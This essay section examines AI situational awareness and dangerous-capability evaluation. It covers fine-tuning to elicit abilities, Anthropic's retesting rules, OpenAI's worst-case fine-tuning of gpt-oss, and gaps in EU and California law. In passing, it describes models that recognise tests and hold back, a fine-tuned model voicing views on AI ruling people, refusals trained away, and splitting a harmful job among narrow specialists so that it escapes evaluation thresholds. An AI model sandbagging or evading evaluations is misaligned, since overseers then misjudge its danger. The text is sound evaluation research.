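A specialist fine-tuned from a general model is very different from a Go network, even if both do only one job. OpenAI's contest programmer o1-ioi started from o1's weights, which had already learned from text about programming contests, graders and probably OpenAI itself. There is no particular reason to think further training on programming problems erased that knowledge. The copy of GPT-4o trained on insecure code, for example, still produced opinions about AI ruling over people.

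Narrow training can damage such knowledge, as it damaged other abilities in the model that imitated mathematics solutions. It can also make the knowledge unnecessary. After Berglund and colleagues rewarded their model for answering in German, it tended to do so even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The facts about Pangolin had helped it find the reward, but answering in German had become a habit, rather like the organisms' response to Ofria's inputs.

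The output format also limits how a network can use what it has learned. A BERT copy that can only answer "positive" or "negative" might retain some facts about AI from Wikipedia, but they can affect only which label it picks. A specialist network that has learned no such facts can still inherit a rule based on them from a general model. For example, when GPT-6 Astra writes the weights of a small puzzle-playing network, it could in principle include a rule for recognising evaluations. Lehmann's experiments gave no sign of this.

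By contrast, generalist game agents without language train on many tasks but learn few facts. XLand's agent had to work out what kind of situation it was in, and in hide and seek it had to stay out of another player's sight, a little like a dog that waits until nobody is looking. But the other players were part of the game and did not train or test the agent.

Cotra's dogs also suggest that an agent can have some situational awareness without language. People reward and punish dogs directly, so dogs benefit from noticing who is watching. An agent without language might learn something similar if its training included many different tests, each with visible signs and each affecting its reward. Unlike Ofria's organisms, it would see enough variety to learn what tests have in common. It might then recognise a new one, though it still wouldn't know what a company or a neural network is.

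Gato is an intermediate case. Because it used the same weights for text and movement, the text it trained on could have influenced its movements, but Reed and colleagues didn't test whether it did.

Berglund, Li, Heidari and their colleagues compared models of different sizes, from different companies and at different stages of training, but none of them trained narrow and broad networks side by side to see which developed situational awareness. A fair comparison would need at least four language models with the same design and amount of training. Two would learn a single task and two would learn many, and one of each pair would train on text with everything about AI removed. If content matters more than breadth, the narrow model trained on text about AI should do better on questions about its own situation than the broad model trained without it. Cotra's argument allows for a different result,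 because a capable enough broad model might work out what it is from clues in the remaining text.

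## Capability evaluations: testing a model and testing what its recipe can produce

A capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do, often to help a company or a government decide whether it is safe to release. The evaluator tests one checkpoint. Other people may later fine-tune that checkpoint, give it better tools or use the same recipe to train another model, and the test results don't measure what the resulting systems can do. For example, AlphaZero's chess network can't play Go, but its recipe can produce a network that does.

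Evaluators can therefore measure two different things. In the notation used earlier, with B for the tested checkpoint and s for the score on some dangerous task, they are:

present score = s(B)

reachable score = the highest s(R(B, D)) for any training data D that someone could afford to collect and use

An evaluator can try only a few kinds of further training, so the best score found is a lower limit on the highest score that further training could reach. That highest score rises as training methods improve and computing gets cheaper, even if the checkpoint stays the same. Someone who has the recipe but not the checkpoint must start from random weights, which usually costs far more than training the checkpoint further.

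### Fine-tuning as elicitation

Companies used to estimate the danger of their open-weight models, which anyone can download, by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this tests only the released version. An attacker can train the refusals away, and people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

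Private weights raise a similar problem, because thieves could steal them and some companies let customers fine-tune their models. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required testers to work on versions without safety training. Testers had to fine-tune these versions at least to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less, and had to consider what else a realistic attacker might add. Anthropic also left a margin in case someone improved a stolen model in the months after testing, though it said the size of such improvements was very difficult to estimate.

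In fine-tuning as elicitation, the evaluator trains the model to bring out what it can do. A model can fail a test even though its weights contain the necessary knowledge, because it refuses, misuses a tool, answers in the wrong form, or recognises the test and holds back. A little training can remove these obstacles, but a lot can also give the model knowledge it lacked, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the ability was there all along. Whether it was there matters little to an attacker, but it matters to an evaluator who wants to predict what ordinary users will get.

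### When to test again

Because the reachable score keeps rising, a company also needs a rule for when to repeat its tests. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online critique of a later version, the first version required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

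Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing. If a developer doubles the computing used for training and also finds a method that makes each unit twice as effective, effective compute quadruples. This trigger catches new models that are much stronger than the last one tested. The three-month rule was for models that had stopped changing while people found better ways to use or fine-tune them.

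In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It had finished one round three days late and thought the short interval encouraged rushed work. Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) also records that some of the tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company judged the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" to be low. But an employee who worked on the policy wrote in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that there had been significant under-elicitation, though the models were far enough from the danger thresholds that it did not matter.

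The extension was probably reasonable at the time, since one careful test every six months is more useful than two poor ones. Anthropic used calendar time as a stand-in for accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation because nobody had a metric for their effect. The first version of the policy had also mentioned a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic conceded that its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence.

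The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaces the old triggers with a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all publicly released models and some internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Older models are still covered, but deciding what counts as "significantly" more capable now takes judgement instead of a fixed multiple. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, welcomes the reports as more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

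One threshold in the new policy concerns the recipe more than any checkpoint. It applies if AI models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if automated research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A model could contribute to this speedup without being able to do anything dangerous itself. The danger would come from the models it helped build.

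### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most thorough published attempt to estimate a reachable score came in August 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, that level means giving novices real help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

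Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. Its scores on general tests held up.
2. For biology, they trained it by reinforcement learning to search the web while answering. The training data included laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 had inserted errors for the model to find.
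3. For cybersecurity, they trained a separate version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. They compared these specialists with o3 and with other open models of the time.

The released checkpoint's biology scores can be misleading. The checkpoint scored 0 on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, but the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Some other biology scores rose less, and the fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at debugging laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 overall.

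Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. The specialist's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. In more realistic simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access didn't help much either, because the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts. It mostly failed for general reasons that more practice on security problems did little to fix, such as managing its time badly, mishandling tools and giving up on good approaches too early.

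OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High level, and the company released the model. This is fairly convincing for gpt-oss in 2025, since few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But the tests give only a lower bound on what further training could produce. Wallace and colleagues used small training sets and simple tools, and they left open whether further pretraining on biology would help. They had some evidence that it wouldn't help much, since gpt-oss was trained on about half as much biology text as OpenAI's o4-mini, yet the two did about equally well on the biology tests.

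Wallace and colleagues compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models that they had not fine-tuned. Those models would probably have scored higher with the same treatment, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. This errs on the side of caution, but a small advance isn't necessarily safe, because a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, can add up to a dangerous model.

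The cybersecurity result may also soon be out of date. If a lack of general skills was the main obstacle, the next general model could overcome it without extra security training, much as o3 overtook the specialised o1-ioi in programming contests. An evaluator would have to repeat the whole exercise for that model.

### A job with five steps

A model with a high average score may still be unable to finish a job. For instance, the long-form biology questions cover five stages of creating a threat, and a model could do well on average while failing completely at one stage.

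Suppose a harmful job has five steps and all of them must succeed. Five specialists each succeed at their own step 90% of the time and at any other step 10% of the time. A generalist succeeds at each step 80% of the time. When different specialists do the steps, someone has to pass the work on four times, and each handover might also fail.

| System | Calculation | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
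| Five specialists, perfect handovers | 0.9⁵ | 59% |
| Five specialists, each handover works 90% of the time | 0.9⁵ × 0.9⁴ | 39% |
| One generalist | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
| One specialist alone | 0.9 × 0.1⁴ | 0.009% |

An evaluator who tests the specialists one at a time sees only the last row and might call each of them harmless. The 39% is the risk from someone who has all five and can connect them, and that person could approach 59% by improving the handovers. The generalist's 33% is lower but may matter more, because anyone who can use one model can reach it without assembling anything. Together, the specialists do better than the generalist only if each handover works more than about 86% of the time.

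All these figures assume that the steps fail independently, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. That assumption can be badly wrong. With an 80% success rate at every step, the generalist finishes 80% of jobs if its failures all fall on the same jobs, but none if every job has exactly one failed step. With perfect handovers, the five specialists could finish anywhere from 50% to 90%. Step-by-step scores therefore can't replace a test of the whole job.

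These figures are also for a single attempt at each step. If someone can check each step and repeat it once after a failure, the generalist's chance of success at each step rises to 1 − 0.2² = 96%, and its chance of finishing rises from 33% to 82%. With one retry at every step and handover, the specialists' chance of finishing rises from 39% to 91%. A success rate too low for a useful product can still be dangerous if failures are easy to notice and retry.

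### What to report with a score

All the scores in a report about one model should come from one checkpoint, or the report should list the exceptions. With routers and special leaderboard versions, the model can change while its name stays the same. Even careful researchers can't always use a single checkpoint. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and they warn that their figures aren't exactly comparable with those in the model card, which used the released version.

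Evaluators should also report what they tuned for each task. Even with fixed weights, they can specialise the prompts, tools and arrangement of agents. *ST-Bench* examines this kind of tuning by comparing separate and shared workflows for teams of agents. Each method tunes one workflow for each of 100 tasks, and then one for each of 16 categories. Both sets of workflows answer the same 492 new questions, with GPT-5 as the underlying model throughout.

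Each task's score is the share of questions with a realistic numerical result multiplied by the share of scientific targets those results meet. A team that gets realistic results on 60% of the questions and meets half the targets scores 0.3. The 100 task scores add up to a total out of 100. A single GPT-5 agent scored 11.0. GPTSwarm scored 30.3 with separate tuning and 32.0 with shared tuning, and another method, W4S, scored 29.4 and 26.0 respectively. Most of the gain over the single agent came from getting usable results more often, not from better ones. The best teams also took about four and a half times as long.

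Publishing the two versions together keeps readers from crediting GPT-5 alone with a score that took 100 separate rounds of tuning. The AutoAgents comparison is unfair, though, because the version with shared tuning attempted at most five questions per category. Its low score of 8.2 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of sharing.

The tuned teams had not seen the questions in ST-Bench, but both versions had practised on other questions from the same tasks. The paper's claim that some shared workflows generalise to "held-out sibling tasks" is therefore too strong. To test it, the researchers would have to leave whole tasks out of the tuning, as FLAN's developers did with whole clusters of tasks. If they then allowed some training on the new task, they should report how much, along with the score from training on it from scratch, which is needed to measure any gain from transfer.

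An average can also hide how often a model fails at something it can usually do. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants. They ran each question six times and calculated the chance that four of those runs, drawn at random, are all correct. If c of the six are correct, that chance is

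C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one wrong answer in six, the ordinary accuracy is 83% but this stricter score is only 5/15, or 33%. They then multiplied the strict scores of the four variants, so a model gets full marks only for being right every time on all of them.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict measure. Small differences between models on a single try became much larger on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the first and 29.4 points on the second (63.0% against 92.4%). These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong.

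Kelly and colleagues also provide a rough check on the independence assumption. Gemini 4 Carbon got a question right in all four tries 93.8% of the time on average. If its failures on the four variants were independent, it would get all of them right about 0.938⁴ = 77.4% of the time. It actually did so 80.5% of the time. Failures on similar questions were therefore close to independent, though failures on successive steps of one long job might not be.

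The right measure for judging risk depends on the consequences of failure. An attacker who can try again in private needs only one success. With 16 tries at each group of questions, 14 of the 18 models scored 100% for getting at least one answer right, and the other four scored at least 98.5%. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional security challenges. That may be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. Consistency matters more for attacks on live systems and for agents that work without supervision.

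Evaluators need to count refusals separately from failures. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. That makes sense for harmless questions about mugs, but in a test of dangerous abilities it would make a model look less capable than it is, as happened with gpt-oss in biology.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. It estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The index is useful for following general progress, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but it is much less useful for judging a particular danger. Two models with the same index could differ a lot in biology, and a fine-tuned copy could gain a dangerous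 skill while its index stays the same or falls. A set of five specialist models has no index unless someone tests it as one system.

### What the law counts as general

Lawmakers in the European Union and California have written definitions that depend on the generality of a single model. Open Future (2025), a digital policy organisation, quotes the EU's AI Act as covering "general-purpose" models that display "significant generality". Such a model must perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and developers must be able to build it into many other systems. The generality of AlphaZero's recipe therefore doesn't make its chess network a general-purpose model under the Act.

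"Significant generality" has no unit of measurement, so the European Commission uses training compute as a rough substitute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A draft of its guidelines combined a threshold of 10²² FLOP with the ability to generate text or images, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines of July 2025 raised the threshold to 10²³ FLOP and still required that a model be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines exclude models that only play chess or video games from the definition, even if they meet the compute threshold.

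That is a sensible way to treat a chess program, but a specialist trained from scratch for one step of a harmful job would fall outside the definition for the same reason, and so would the other four. The AI Act also has rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring, which can apply to narrow systems, but they wouldn't help much if nobody declares the harmful use.

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines suggest testing this by whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects this to happen only in exceptional cases. If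 the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk, according to Freshfields, another law firm.

If a model used 10²⁴ FLOP in training, a modifier would cross the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Five people could each use 10²³ FLOP to make a specialist for one step of a job, and none would cross it. Each would have used 10% of the original compute, but together they would have used 50%. The compute test is also a poor guide to the danger of a single modified copy. Removing refusals can take relatively little training, yet it accounted for much of the rise in gpt-oss's biology scores.

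The high limit makes sense because thousands of small companies fine-tune models for harmless purposes, and classifying each of them as a provider would be expensive and mostly produce paperwork. The original developer also keeps its own duties and is usually better placed to test which capabilities fine-tuning could bring out.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, starts from a similar idea. It covers "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model counts as a "frontier" model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model. Including this later training suits the way companies now build general models better than counting pretraining alone, but the total still covers only one model at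 a time.

| Legal test | Five specialists trained from scratch | Five fine-tuned copies of one general model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, "significant generality" | Covers none of them if each is narrow | Covers the original model |
| Commission guidelines on modified models | Do not apply | Add duties only for a modifier who makes a significant change, normally with over a third of the original compute |
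| SB 53, "frontier model" | Covers none of them if each is narrow | Covers the original if it used more than 10²⁶ operations |

Regulators could start from a harmful job, list the steps it requires, and look for models that can do each one, including general models that could write the plan and pass work between the models. Testing every combination of models would be impractical, because 20 specialists form 15,504 possible sets of five, most of which would be useless together. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required evaluators to do something similar by mapping the likely attackers, their routes to causing harm and the skills they lacked. An evaluator who knows which skill is missing can then check whether another company's model, or a few weeks of fine-tuning, would supply it.
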